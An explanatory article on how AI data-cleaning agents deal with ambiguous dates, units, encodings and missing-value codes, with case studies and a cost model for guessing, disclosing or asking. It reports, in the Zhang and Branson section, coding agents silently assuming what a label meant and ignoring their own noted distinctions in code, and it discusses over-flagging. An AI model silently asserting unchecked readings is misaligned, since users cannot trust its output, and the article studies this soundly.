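# How AI Agents Should Handle Ambiguity That the Data Cannot Resolve

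## When data do not say how they should be read

Data cleaning turns a raw file into one that a person or a program can analyse, for example by putting dates into a single format, correcting errors and filling gaps. Analysts used to do this by hand or with scripts that followed fixed rules. Many now give it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reads files, writes code and runs it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

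Raw files seldom include full instructions for reading them. The date 04/03/2026 can mean 3 April or 4 March, and a column headed "weight" may hold kilograms or pounds. To use such values, an agent needs a *convention*, a rule for reading raw values, such as taking the day before the month, treating weights as kilograms, or decoding text as UTF-8 (a scheme for storing text as bytes). A *reading* is what the data mean under one convention. Usually something in the file or its documentation shows which convention applies, but sometimes nothing does and the agent still has to deliver a table.

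### From the raw file to the clean copy

An agent starts by looking at the file, often only at part of it. The University of Maine System's guide *ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names and data types, then writes and runs Python code. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may not fully analyze a large or badly structured file, and tells users to review the assumptions as well as the code.

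Next the agent plans its operations and turns them into code. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes CleanAgent, a system that calls ready-made functions. The sample call passes the column "Admission Date" and the pattern MM/DD/YYYY to a function named clean_date. Whether the pattern describes the input dates or the desired output, the function cannot rewrite 04/03/2026 until something has fixed which number is the month. The agent picks a convention at this point, and the choice can be easy to miss because it may take up only half a line of code.

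The agent in *DeepPrep* (2026) runs each operation it adds and looks at the intermediate table before choosing the next. That helps with steps that fail visibly, but swapping the day and month causes no visible failure because the intermediate table is still full of valid dates. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of data agents, makes the same distinction between code that executes successfully and preparation that preserves the meaning of the data.

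*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) sets out a more cautious workflow in five steps. The agent profiles the file (its types, gaps and value ranges), lists suspicious values, runs exact checks on them, derives rules from the evidence, and then decides whether to repair each value, flag it, keep it or pass it to a person. The repair scripts keep the original values, and the agent writes a *provenance record*, a log of where each output value came from and which operations and assumptions produced it. Fadlallah recognises that a suspicious value may reflect an "undocumented convention" rather than an error. However, Fadlallah's example of a safe repair is standardising a timestamp format. This is safe when the agent knows the source format, but if it does not, standardising 04/03/2026 means choosing between 4 March and 3 April.

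The clean copy usually shows no trace of the choice. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* points out that 02/04/03 can mean 2 April 2003, 4 February 2003 or 3 April 2002, depending on the reader's country, and recommends the order year-month-day. This is sound advice for whoever creates a file. But when an agent follows it on somebody else's file and turns 04/03/2026 into 2026-04-03, the new date doesn't show that the original was ambiguous. If the agent guessed wrong, the result is a *silent error*, which is a wrong result in the normal format with no sign that anything may be wrong.

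### Unclear requests, unclear values and unfinished reading

Suppose a user asks for revenue by quarter at a company whose financial year begins in February. "Quarter" could mean a calendar quarter or a financial one. The ambiguity is in the request, and the user can easily resolve it because they know what they meant. Much of the research on ambiguity concerns requests of this kind. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 306 data-preparation tasks, sorts ambiguous requests into three classes and treats irregular data values as a separate problem.

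Data values can be ambiguous even when the user's request is clear. For example, the user may not know whether a supplier writes the day or the month first. The clerk who typed the dates or the programmer who set up the export knows, but both may have left the company years ago.

An agent can resolve ordinary uncertainty by reading more of the data. Xu and colleagues describe a table whose visible sample holds only dates like 2024/02/14, while row 10,000 reads February 15 2024. Code based on the sample breaks at that row, but scanning the whole column would have revealed the second format. An agent that has seen only twenty rows of a long file does not yet know whether it faces an ambiguity. Xu and colleagues' benchmark excludes any repair of meaning that the tables and the request together cannot determine, so its scores are mainly evidence about how agents handle unclear requests and data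 they have not fully read.

An *unresolvable ambiguity* is one where two or more readings are still possible after the agent has used all the data, documentation and context it can reach. Whether an ambiguity is unresolvable therefore depends on the agent's access. An agent with the supplier's earlier invoices may be able to resolve an ambiguity that an agent with only the file cannot. The readings need not be equally likely. If one has a 95% chance of being right, the other is still possible, and whether to act on the likelier reading is a separate decision.

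Many unresolvable ambiguities are harmless. A *material ambiguity* is one whose possible readings give different answers to the question being asked.

### Four invoices

A file holds four invoices and the user wants totals by calendar quarter. The dates could be month-first or day-first.

| Date in the file | Amount | Month-first reading | Day-first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04/03/2026 | 200 | 3 April (second quarter) | 4 March (first quarter) |
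| 05/06/2026 | 300 | 6 May (second quarter) | 5 June (second quarter) |
| 01/02/2026 | 500 | 2 January (first quarter) | 1 February (first quarter) |
| 07/08/2026 | 400 | 8 July (third quarter) | 7 August (third quarter) |

Reading the dates month-first gives sales of 500 in each of the first two quarters, while reading them day-first gives 700 and 300. A manager comparing the two quarters would see flat sales under the first convention and a fall of more than half under the second. Third-quarter sales are 400 and the year's total is 1,400 under both.

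All four dates are ambiguous, but only the invoice for 200 affects the quarterly total. The ambiguity would not affect the annual total, because swapping day and month never changes the year. All four dates would matter for calculating how many days each invoice is overdue. Even for quarterly totals, the ambiguity could have affected more of the invoices, since 108 of the 144 possible pairings of two numbers from 1 to 12 fall in a different quarter when day and month are swapped.

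*Over-flagging* means asking or warning about matters that the evidence already settles or that do not affect the result. For example, an agent over-flags if it interrupts the user about date order when the user only wants the annual total.

The calendar is only weak evidence for how to read the dates on the four invoices. Reading them day-first puts the 500 invoice on a Sunday, which might count against that reading, but reading them month-first puts the 200 invoice on Good Friday. Billing software runs on both days, so neither reading can be ruled out.

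### What settles a date column

Knowing where a file comes from can help an agent read its dates, but it doesn't always settle their order. W3C's *Date formats* gives month-first as the American order, day-first as the order in most of Europe and year-first as the Japanese one. It adds that the American order is sometimes used in Canada, so a Canadian supplier's address would leave the dates on the four invoices ambiguous.

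A day number above 12 is much stronger evidence. There is no seventeenth month, so 17/04/2026 has only a day-first reading, and if one convention produced the whole column, that row settles all the others. How often does a column contain no such row? Each month has twelve days numbered 12 or less, which makes 144 in a year. A date drawn at random therefore fails to settle the order with probability 144/365, or about 39%. (Twelve of the 144, such as 05/05, mean the same thing either way, but they settle nothing for their neighbours.) For *n* independent dates, the chance that every one of them fails is

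(144/365)ⁿ

With four dates, as in the invoice file, this is 2.4%, or about one file in 41. With ten dates, it is about one in 11,000.

The calculation assumes that the dates are spread across the month and that the whole column follows one convention. Neither assumption holds for ordinary business files, so longer files can have the problem too, even though those figures make it look confined to very short ones.

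Rents and subscriptions often fall on the first of the month. In a day-first file, such dates run 01/01, 01/02 and so on to 01/12, so no row has a day number above 12 that would show which convention the file uses, however many years it covers. Read month-first, the same dates become the first twelve days of January. Anyone who knows that the rows are rents will find this absurd, but that knowledge has to come from outside the date column.

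Merged files break the other assumption, that every row in a column follows the same convention. Suppose a company merges the ledgers of two suppliers. A row reading 17/04/2026 shows that one supplier puts the day first, but it doesn't settle the order for the other supplier's rows. If the second supplier contributed only three rows, there is about a one in sixteen chance that all three are ambiguous, even if the merged file has thousands of clear rows. A column that contains both 17/04/2026 and 04/17/2026 must use two conventions, and if the merge dropped the field naming the source, the agent cannot tell which one applies to 04/03/2026. Xu and colleagues give the example of a column containing both 2020-01-02 and 09/04/2021, where the first date doesn't show how to read the second.

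The order or timing of the rows can also provide evidence. If invoice numbers rise with time, and 12/01/2026 comes just before 01/02/2026, only day-first keeps the two dates in order. If the four-invoice file had been saved on 20 July 2026, day-first would date the 400 invoice 7 August, after the file was saved, so month-first would be close to certain.

Software may not do any of this reasoning. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, reads a date like 04/03/2026 according to a setting called DateStyle, whatever the rest of the column contains, and raises an error only when a month or day is out of range (*Date/Time Input Interpretation*). With the setting on month-first, a day-first sales ledger stops loading at its first 17/04/2026 and somebody investigates, but the day-first file of rents loads without an error, with days and months swapped.

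### Units, bytes, clocks and codes

Units can present the same difficulty as dates. Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, used routine hospital records from Romania and had to interpret glucose results such as 45. In milligrams per decilitre, the unit they wanted, 45 would count as low blood sugar by the study's threshold of 70. They instead read it as 4.5 millimoles per litre with the decimal point lost, which converts to an unremarkable 81 milligrams per decilitre. They flagged each converted value and reran their main models without those records.

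Sometimes the unit can be inferred from the values. In *Extraction of echocardiographic data from the electronic medical record*, a study of heart scans, measurements in centimetres and in millimetres formed two separate clusters, and converting the values in the 2,132 centimetre reports to millimetres produced no new extreme outliers. Documentation is less dependable. *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data*, which covers UK Biobank's family-doctor records, reports that units were rarely found in the data and that the data dictionaries were often unreliable. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites research in which missing or inconsistent units affected up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

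The same bytes can be read as different text depending on the encoding, the table that turns bytes into characters. W3C's *What is a character encoding, and why should I care?* gives the example of byte 233, which is é in ISO 8859-1 and the Cyrillic щ in ISO 8859-5. In a French surname, the neighbouring letters show that the byte is é. Encodings that differ for only a few bytes are harder to tell apart. Byte 164 is a generic currency sign in ISO 8859-1 and the euro sign in ISO 8859-15, so the choice of encoding can determine which currency a price is in.

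Local times repeat when clocks go back. In New York on 4 November 2018, 1:30 in the morning came once in daylight time and again an hour later in standard time. According to PostgreSQL's *Handling of Invalid or Ambiguous Timestamps*, the database accepts such an entry and assumes standard time, the later of the two. A log that records only local time might show one event at 1:50, before the change, and another at 1:10, after it. The events happened twenty minutes apart, but the database would put them forty minutes apart and in the wrong order.

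Some numbers in a dataset are codes rather than measurements. The Mauna Loa record of carbon dioxide in the air uses -99.99 to mark a missing measurement. *Missing Values and Records*, a DS100 textbook chapter, counts seven such rows out of 738. A concentration cannot be negative, so an agent that checks the range will catch these values. But in a column of bank balances, -99 could be a missing-value code or an overdraft.

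Zero is a worse placeholder for missing data because it is often a real value. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* documents a medical dataset whose original repository listed no missing values, although some patients had a blood pressure or body mass index of 0. The corrected version changes zeros to missing in five columns but keeps them in the count of pregnancies, where zero is a valid value. If a clerk ever typed 0 in that column to mean "not asked", nobody could tell from the number.

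### Four responses

An agent that meets a material ambiguity it cannot resolve has four options. It can choose the most likely reading and carry on, reporting 500 for the first quarter because, say, most of the company's suppliers are American. It can do the same and add a *disclosure*, a statement to the user or a machine-readable record of the assumption it made and what depends on it. It can stop before committing to a reading, either by asking the user or data owner a *clarifying question* or by calling a *halt*, which leaves the affected data unchanged or ends the run until someone decides. Finally, it can compute the result under every reading, an approach with a long history in database theory. It would then report that the first two quarters came to either 500 and 500 or 700 and 300, and that the third came to 400 whichever way the supplier writes its dates.

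## What has gone wrong when a convention was assumed in silence

People and software can choose an interpretation and continue without noticing that they had a choice, which is not true of the other responses. The best-documented failures of this kind long predate AI agents.

### A file in the wrong unit

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because its navigators read numbers in pound-force seconds as newton-seconds. Both units measure impulse, a thruster's force multiplied by how long it fires. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

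NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the mistake to a mismatch of units. The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed, and the small thruster firings that kept the wheels from spinning too fast also nudged it off its path. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the trajectory. A written specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor.

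Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. With the corrected values, the estimate was 57 kilometres, and the craft could not survive below about 80.

Formatting faults kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they saw that the numbers seemed too small. They could not easily measure the discrepancy, because tracking from Earth shows motion towards or away from Earth and the firings pushed mostly sideways. They also relied on email instead of the project's formal system for reporting problems. On 27 September, four days after the loss, they discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the cause was found two days later. NASA's board then recommended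 a check of units throughout the Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way to Mars, and an audit of all the data that the navigation and spacecraft teams exchanged.

The specification clearly stated the unit, but the file used a different one. An agent that looked up the unit would have made the same mistake as the navigators, so choosing the most likely reading would not have saved the orbiter. A disclosure such as "impulse taken as newton-seconds, as specified" would have helped only if it had reached someone who knew which unit the software actually used, and the board found that the teams communicated poorly.

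A clarifying question would probably have worked. The navigators had reason to ask one in April, and when they did ask the engineers, the answer took two days. Calculating the trajectory in both units would also have exposed the danger, but somebody would first have had to suspect the units. The most useful evidence was the spacecraft's own calculation of its velocity changes, which it sent to Earth in the correct units. The navigators did not learn of this until long after launch, and the board thought that comparing it with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

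### Genes that became dates

When a researcher opens or pastes a list of genes in Microsoft Excel, the program by default converts some gene names to dates, changing SEPT2 to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* attributes such conversions to rules designed for business files, where such entries are usually dates.

Researchers first described the problem in 2004. Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) searched the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. These papers had 23,861 converted names in total, or about 34 each, few enough to miss easily in a list of thousands.

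The publicity did not help much. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found the problem in 3,436 of 11,117 papers published from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. The yearly share stayed between 28% and 33% throughout. The higher overall figure does not mean that researchers had become more careless since the earlier survey. Abeysooriya and colleagues covered many more journals, and they also counted five-digit numbers, which appear when someone reformats a converted date as a number. (Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900.)

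Excel can also convert the same gene list differently on two computers, depending on their language settings. Abeysooriya and colleagues found the gene AGO2 turned into Aug-02, probably by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and MEI1 turned into May-01, perhaps by one set to Dutch.

Some of the damage is permanent because Excel converts the names of some different genes to the same date. MARCH1 and MARC1, for example, both become Mar-01. In *Gene Updater*, Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) present a tool that turns the dates back into gene names, but the user has to pick the gene for Mar-01 and Mar-02. They tried it on 28 affected files from papers published in June 2022. Six of these contained one of the two dates and had no column of descriptions to show which gene it meant. In the 2016 survey, 166 of the 987 affected files had no other information, such as accession numbers,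 from which a reader could infer the original names.

How much these errors matter depends on the research question. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge an argument that they seldom affect a paper's conclusions, which is plausible when a few dozen names out of thousands are wrong. But Koh and colleagues point out that software for finding patterns among genes cannot recognise a date as a gene name, so the converted genes drop out of the analysis. Nearly all the SEPT genes are vulnerable, so anyone studying that family could lose most of its genes.

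The committee responsible for human gene names acted before Microsoft did. *The importance of being the HGNC* describes how it changed 27 names, so that MARCH1, for example, became MARCHF1. In October 2023, Microsoft widely released an Excel setting that turns off the conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). That was 19 years after the conversions were first described, and users still have to find the setting and change it.

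Disclosure would have caught most of these errors. A message that Excel had changed 34 entries in a column to dates would have alarmed any geneticist, because a column of genes contains no dates. Leaving the text unchanged, or keeping the original beside the converted value, would have prevented the errors altogether. Asking about each column would also have worked, but it would have been over-flagging, because accountants opening ordinary ledgers would have had to answer the same question.

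### Meanings that agents did not look up

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested whether AI agents make similar assumptions. Zhang and Branson gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the data, analysis code and papers from eight studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert the recordings into a common format, and each agent tried each dataset three times. Two people then rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions against conversions that the researchers had written by hand. The request was detailed, but the agents often had to work out what the data meant, so this is evidence about ambiguous values more than ambiguous requests.

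The study classes an error as ASSUME when the agent held a false belief about what the data mean and did not check it against the files, documentation or code. VARNAME is a special case in which the false belief came from a confusing variable name.

The clearest example is a dataset that records a mouse's choice as -1, 0 or +1. In this dataset +1 means left, though many readers would expect it to mean right, as on the horizontal axis of a graph. All three Claude Code runs assumed +1 meant right and so swapped left and right throughout, while all three Codex runs found the correct rule in the source code of the laboratory's software.

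The agents tested their output by training a decoder, a program that predicts a mouse's behaviour from its brain activity. This test could not reveal the swap, because a decoder learns swapped labels as easily as correct ones. But anyone who later used the converted data to find which brain cells are active before a left turn of the wheel would instead find the cells active before a right turn.

In another dataset, columns named R and L record which side the mouse was supposed to lick. Four of the six runs treated R as the side it actually licked. The intended and actual sides are the same whenever the mouse responds correctly, so a quick look at the data might not expose the mistake.

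A third dataset stores each imaging plane (one slice of brain tissue) in its own file, although a single recording session can cover up to eight planes at once. All six runs treated every file as a separate session. Each agent had correctly distinguished files from sessions in its working notes, then ignored the distinction in its code.

All three ambiguities were resolvable, and the best response was to read further, as the agents had been instructed to do. Zhang and Branson had noticed in early trials that agents guessed what fields meant from the field names, so their prompt required agents to compare the paper, code and data before converting anything.

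Failing that, asking the laboratory would have settled the left-right convention, and a prominent disclosure might have done so too. One of the Claude Code scripts did contain a comment saying that -1 meant left, but the comment presented this as fact and was inside the code, where few users would look. Running the decoder under both readings would have been less useful, because its accuracy would have been about the same each time. An agent might then have concluded that the ambiguity was harmless, which would be true for the accuracy score but not for many other uses of the same file.

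Newer models did better, but the problem remained. With a revised prompt, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91% on the ratings of individual decisions. However, 11 of 48 runs with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 passed every automatic check, the same number as with the original pair of models. These checks are too strict, because they can also penalise legitimate choices. Zhang and Branson mention runs that recorded a time in seconds where the reference used minutes, which made no difference to the task.

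A second agent was not a reliable safeguard either. One human reviewer judged 159 decisions to be wrong or concerning. When Claude and Codex reviewed the same work without the handwritten solutions, Claude flagged 45 of the 159. Codex flagged 89, but also flagged 234 decisions that the reviewer had accepted. Some of this disagreement reflects hard judgement calls, since the other human reviewer flagged only 95.

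### Silence without ambiguity

Some well-known data failures don't involve a choice of convention. In early October 2020, Public Health England disclosed that thousands of positive Covid-19 tests were missing from about a week of its daily figures. The agency had been loading laboratory results into an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows, and results beyond that limit were lost. Nobody had misinterpreted the missing rows, so choosing a likelier interpretation or computing results under several would not have helped. Stopping the load at the row limit would have caught the problem immediately, as would a provenance record comparing the number of rows received with the number loaded.

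Most of the failures in Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) are of this kind. Wu documented 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in a personal-assistant system that used language models to run about 40 scheduled jobs. Each failure went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days while the automatic checks reported no problem. In many, a program had discarded an error message or somebody had forgotten a step. One new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

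Two of the incidents that Wu describes in detail resemble mistaking a missing-value code for data, though none involves a misread unit or date. In one, a job that looked for themes across about 290 notes failed partway through, and a logging mistake put the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the next step expected a summary. The language model at that step treated the error messages as news and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the user. This is like including the -99.99 codes in an average of the Mauna Loa record. Choosing the most likely reading carefully would have been enough here, since an error message in place of a summary most likely means that something has failed. Halting would also have worked. The most important repair was to send error messages through a separate channel from the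 data.

The 60-day failure was harder to diagnose. A backup to an external disk kept failing because macOS had denied it access. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. An empty result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the tool lacked permission to look. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the cause in the macOS log. Asking the system's owner would not have helped, because the owner did not know the answer. Reporting both possible meanings of the empty output might have helped, because one of them, a lack of permission, was the real cause. The tools now record a refusal separately from an empty result.

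Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because the collection excludes failures that a test caught at once. Wu cautions that the system's owner may be unusually attentive. No one has independently checked the classification, which Wu carried out with Claude. Claude also helped build the system and drafted the paper.

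### Errors that nobody can count

Case reports show how failures happen but not how often. NASA investigated because it had lost a spacecraft, and missions where someone spots a wrong unit in time are seldom investigated. Wu's collection leaves out failures that were still unnoticed when it closed, so some may have gone unnoticed for longer than 60 days.

The gene surveys do give a rate, but only because a date is obviously out of place in a column of genes, so a script can find it. A date with its day and month swapped does not stand out. Zhang and Branson could detect the swapped left and right labels because they had worked out the correct conversion themselves. Someone who gives a file to an agent to avoid that work has no correct conversion to check the result against.

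## Choosing the likeliest reading and carrying on

An agent can work out most conventions from the file. A column that contains 17/04/2026 puts the day first, and adult body weights that cluster around 170 are almost certainly in pounds. If the agent asked about every convention, it would ask the user dozens of questions about one spreadsheet and nearly always get the answer it expected.

People delegate data cleaning partly to avoid answering questions about the data. *CleanAgent* (Qi and Wang, 2024) is designed to let a data scientist state the requirements once and get back a standardised table. The user can inspect the table and add requirements if something looks wrong, but the agents do not ask questions along the way.

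Ordinary software has guessed for years. *DuckDB's CSV Sniffer* (Holanda, 2023) explains why DuckDB, a database for data analysis, automatically detects how to read CSV files (plain-text tables, usually with commas between the values). Its CSV reader has more than 25 options, and Holanda thinks users should have to set them by hand only for unusual files. Detection is also fast, taking 0.11 seconds on a file of 10.9 million New York taxi trips, compared with 2.43 seconds for loading. An agent should guess better than DuckDB because it can also use the column names, the supplier's address and the knowledge that rents are due on the first of the month.

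### How software infers a convention

DuckDB works out a date format by trying a list of formats on a sample of the rows, 20,480 by default, and dropping any that fail. According to DuckDB's documentation, if several formats remain, it picks the one highest in a fixed order of preference, which puts day-first above month-first.

pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, has the opposite default. According to the current documentation, pandas infers a format from the first value that isn't empty, applies it to the whole column, and reads an ambiguous date month-first unless the user sets an option called dayfirst. With default settings, then, an agent that loaded the four invoices with pandas would report sales of 500 in each of the first two quarters, and one that used DuckDB would report 700 and 300. The file gives no reason to prefer either. An agent that picks a library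 out of habit also picks a date order, perhaps without noticing.

Older versions of pandas could switch date formats partway down a column. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), the proposal that ended this, shows pandas reading 12-01-2000 as 1 December and the next value, 13-01-2000, as 13 January, with no warning. pandas now raises an error at the second date, but it still reads a day-first column of rent dates as month-first if every date falls on or before the 12th of the month.

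Software that detects text encodings relies more on statistics. chardet, a Python library, first looks for decisive evidence, such as a marker at the start of the file that identifies the encoding. If it finds none, it measures how often pairs of adjacent bytes occur, compares those frequencies with the ones typical of each language in each encoding, and picks the best match. chardet's *Performance* reports that the library was right on 99.7% of 3,137 test files, or 88.2% if only the exact encoding counts.

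Most of that gap is deliberate. When two encodings fit, chardet chooses the one that covers more characters, because that encoding will still work if an unusual character turns up later in the file. This is sensible because it accounts for what happens if the guess is wrong. But the 99.7% also includes 24 files in ISO 8859-15 that chardet labelled Windows-1252. Byte 164 is the euro sign in ISO 8859-15 but not in Windows-1252, so the same label on a price list could lose the currency.

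A third approach gives each possibility a probability. Ceritli, Williams and Geddes (2019), in *ptype*, present a program that infers whether a column holds integers, dates, true-or-false values or something else. For each type, ptype has a model of the strings that such a column tends to contain. It starts with every type equally likely and multiplies by the probability of each cell:

P(type | column) ∝ P(type) × P(cell 1 | type) × P(cell 2 | type) × …

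ptype estimates how likely each data type is for a column, allowing for the chance that any cell is a missing-value code or a mistake. For a column containing only NULL and 1, it gives true-or-false a probability of 0.44, integer 0.29 and decimal number 0.26. True-or-false ranks first because Ceritli and colleagues tuned the true-or-false model to make 0 and 1 slightly more likely, so the result depends on their judgement as much as on the column. They suggest asking the user when the probabilities are this close. ptype chose the right type for 93% of 610 test columns and did worst on dates, mainly because of unusual formats.

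The same arithmetic works for the order of day and month. Suppose three-quarters of the company's suppliers write the month first, so the odds before looking at the four invoices are 3 to 1. The numbers in the dates do not change the odds, because each date is a possible day of the year under both readings. The calendar can change them. Month-first puts one invoice on Good Friday, day-first puts one on a Sunday, and the other dates are ordinary weekdays either way. If suppliers send half as many invoices on Good Friday as on a normal weekday, and a sixth as many on a Sunday, then

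odds of month-first = 3 × (1/2 ÷ 1/6) = 9 to 1

The agent can now put the probability of month-first at 0.9. The calendar and the general habits of suppliers contribute equally, since either alone would give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

### Finding the header row

Recent work on CSV headers shows how much inference can improve. A program that loads a CSV file has to decide whether the first row contains column names or data. If it mistakes a row of data for a header, every later total will omit that record.

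To decide whether a CSV file has a header, DuckDB compares the first row with the rest. If a column contains only numbers below the first row but text in the first row, that row is probably a header. When every column is text, the comparison can't settle the question, and DuckDB assumes there is a header. In *Improving Data Preparation for CSV Files with LLMs*, van Renen, Rengert and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 50,000 files from Data.gov, the US government's data portal, and from Wikipedia tables. They used each file twice, once intact and once without its first three rows, which removed the header. DuckDB wrongly detected a header in 9.34% of the headerless Data.gov files and 40.5% of the Wikipedia ones.

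Their own method starts with simple rules, such as that column names are rarely blank. If the rules are inconclusive, it compares the meaning of the words in the first row with those in the next three. It sends the remaining files, about 3% of the total, to the language model GPT-5.2. The error rate was at most 0.5% in both collections, both for files with a header and for files without one.

This is good evidence that a guess can be reliable when the file contains the answer. A program has to take account of what words mean to recognize that "Name, City" looks like a header and "Anna, Oslo" does not. The date 04/03/2026 contains no such clue, so a better model will not necessarily read it more accurately. Van Renen and colleagues themselves oppose handing the whole job to an agent. They argue that many cleaning decisions would depend on knowledge of the field even if agents worked perfectly,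 and their system shows the user the code, an explanation and sample rows before it changes anything.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Whether to act on a guess depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how burdensome the alternatives are. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the burden of asking a question. Let *f* be the burden of writing and reading a disclosure, and *r* the probability that a reader of the disclosure catches a wrong guess in time to prevent the loss.

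| Response | Expected cost | With *p* = 0.9, *L* = 1,000, *c* = 20, *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | (1 − *p*)*L* | 100 |
| Ask | *c* | 20 |
| Guess and disclose | *f* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* | 52 if *r* = 0.5, 12 if *r* = 0.9 |

With these numbers, the expected loss from guessing silently is five times that from asking. Disclosing the guess is better than guessing silently if readers catch more than 2% of wrong guesses, and better than asking only if they catch more than 82% (*r* > 0.82). A silent guess would beat a question only if the agent were more than 98% sure of its reading or the loss from a wrong guess were below 200.

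But the agent can be surer of most conventions than of the date order of the four invoices. Suppose a spreadsheet has 40 columns, the agent is 99.9% sure how to read each one, and a mistake in any of them would again cost 1,000. Guessing them all has an expected cost of 40. Writing and reading 40 disclosures would cost 80 before counting any errors, and asking 40 questions would cost 800. The rule therefore favors silent guessing for the great majority of choices, which is what its defenders mainly want, but not for a material ambiguity where the agent is only 90% sure.

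The idea behind the rule is the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the result isn't positive for any question, the agent acts at once. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, where the uncertainty was about the user's wishes or condition, not about how to read data.

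The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings. One exception was a set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which each question carried a very large penalty. Guessing without asking any questions scored 0 there, while the method scored −0.96 because it still asked too many.

Reducing uncertainty is useful only when it helps with the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) criticizes methods that choose the most informative question, because the answer may not affect the task. Its own method weighs a question's benefit to the task against the burden of asking it, and it did better on ambiguous queries and household planning while asking fewer questions. For the annual total of the four invoices, *L* is zero, so asking about date order would not help, however uncertain the agent was.

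### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the user answers correctly. If the answer is right only with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and asking beats guessing only when *q* exceeds *p* + *c*/*L*, which is 0.92 in the example. A user who replies "probably American" because most suppliers are American has told the agent nothing new, and the question has added 20 to the loss for no benefit. Even an answer that is right 95% of the time raises the expected loss from asking to 70, which is more than the expected loss from disclosing when readers catch half the errors.

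*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) also assumes that answers are correct, but it treats the cost of a question in more detail. In its model, one person oversees several agents. Interrupting that person has a cost, answering the question adds another, and each unfinished task adds a cost for every period of delay. In the paper's example, a coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another agent is waiting for the same person to explain a discount rule.

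The burden of a question therefore depends on what else is waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately can always be optimal. An agent that cannot see the other questions will tend to underestimate *c*, which is an argument for guessing more often when one person supervises many agents. But an agent can often do other work while it waits for an answer, which lowers *c*.

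The rule also needs an accurate *p*. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game and less so in medical diagnosis. If an agent is 99% sure but right only 80% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss from guessing at 10 and go ahead, although the true figure is 200.

*L* may be harder still to estimate, because people often reuse a clean table for questions other than the one it was made for. An agent might reasonably guess the date order for a user who wants annual sales. If a colleague later uses the same table to work out which invoices are overdue, the same guess could be expensive, and nobody will repeat the calculation for the new use.

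### Typical files, whole columns and other people's losses

The 90% in the invoice example is based partly on how suppliers in general write dates. If this supplier writes the day first and the agent relies on that general pattern every month, it will misread every ambiguous file the supplier sends. The errors fall on suppliers with unusual habits, and they don't average out over time.

It can also be unclear which population to use. DuckDB's assumption about headers failed more than four times as often on headerless Wikipedia tables as on headerless government files. Defenders can reply that the test makes the assumption look worse than it is, because headerless files made up half of the test only because van Renen and colleagues had created them, and DuckDB almost never missed a header. If one real file in twenty lacked a header, an error rate of 40.5% on those files would affect about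 2% of all files. Defenders can add that an agent has to rely on some general knowledge whatever it does, and that it can narrow the population, for example to suppliers who use the same billing software.

High accuracy scores are weaker support for choosing the likeliest reading than they seem, because a test needs a known answer. When chardet's developers used a rival detector's test files, they left out four Cyrillic files because nobody could verify the correct encoding. That was reasonable, but it means the score covers only files whose encoding someone could verify. The best counterargument is that such cases are rare, since the four files make up less than 1% of the rival's 472.

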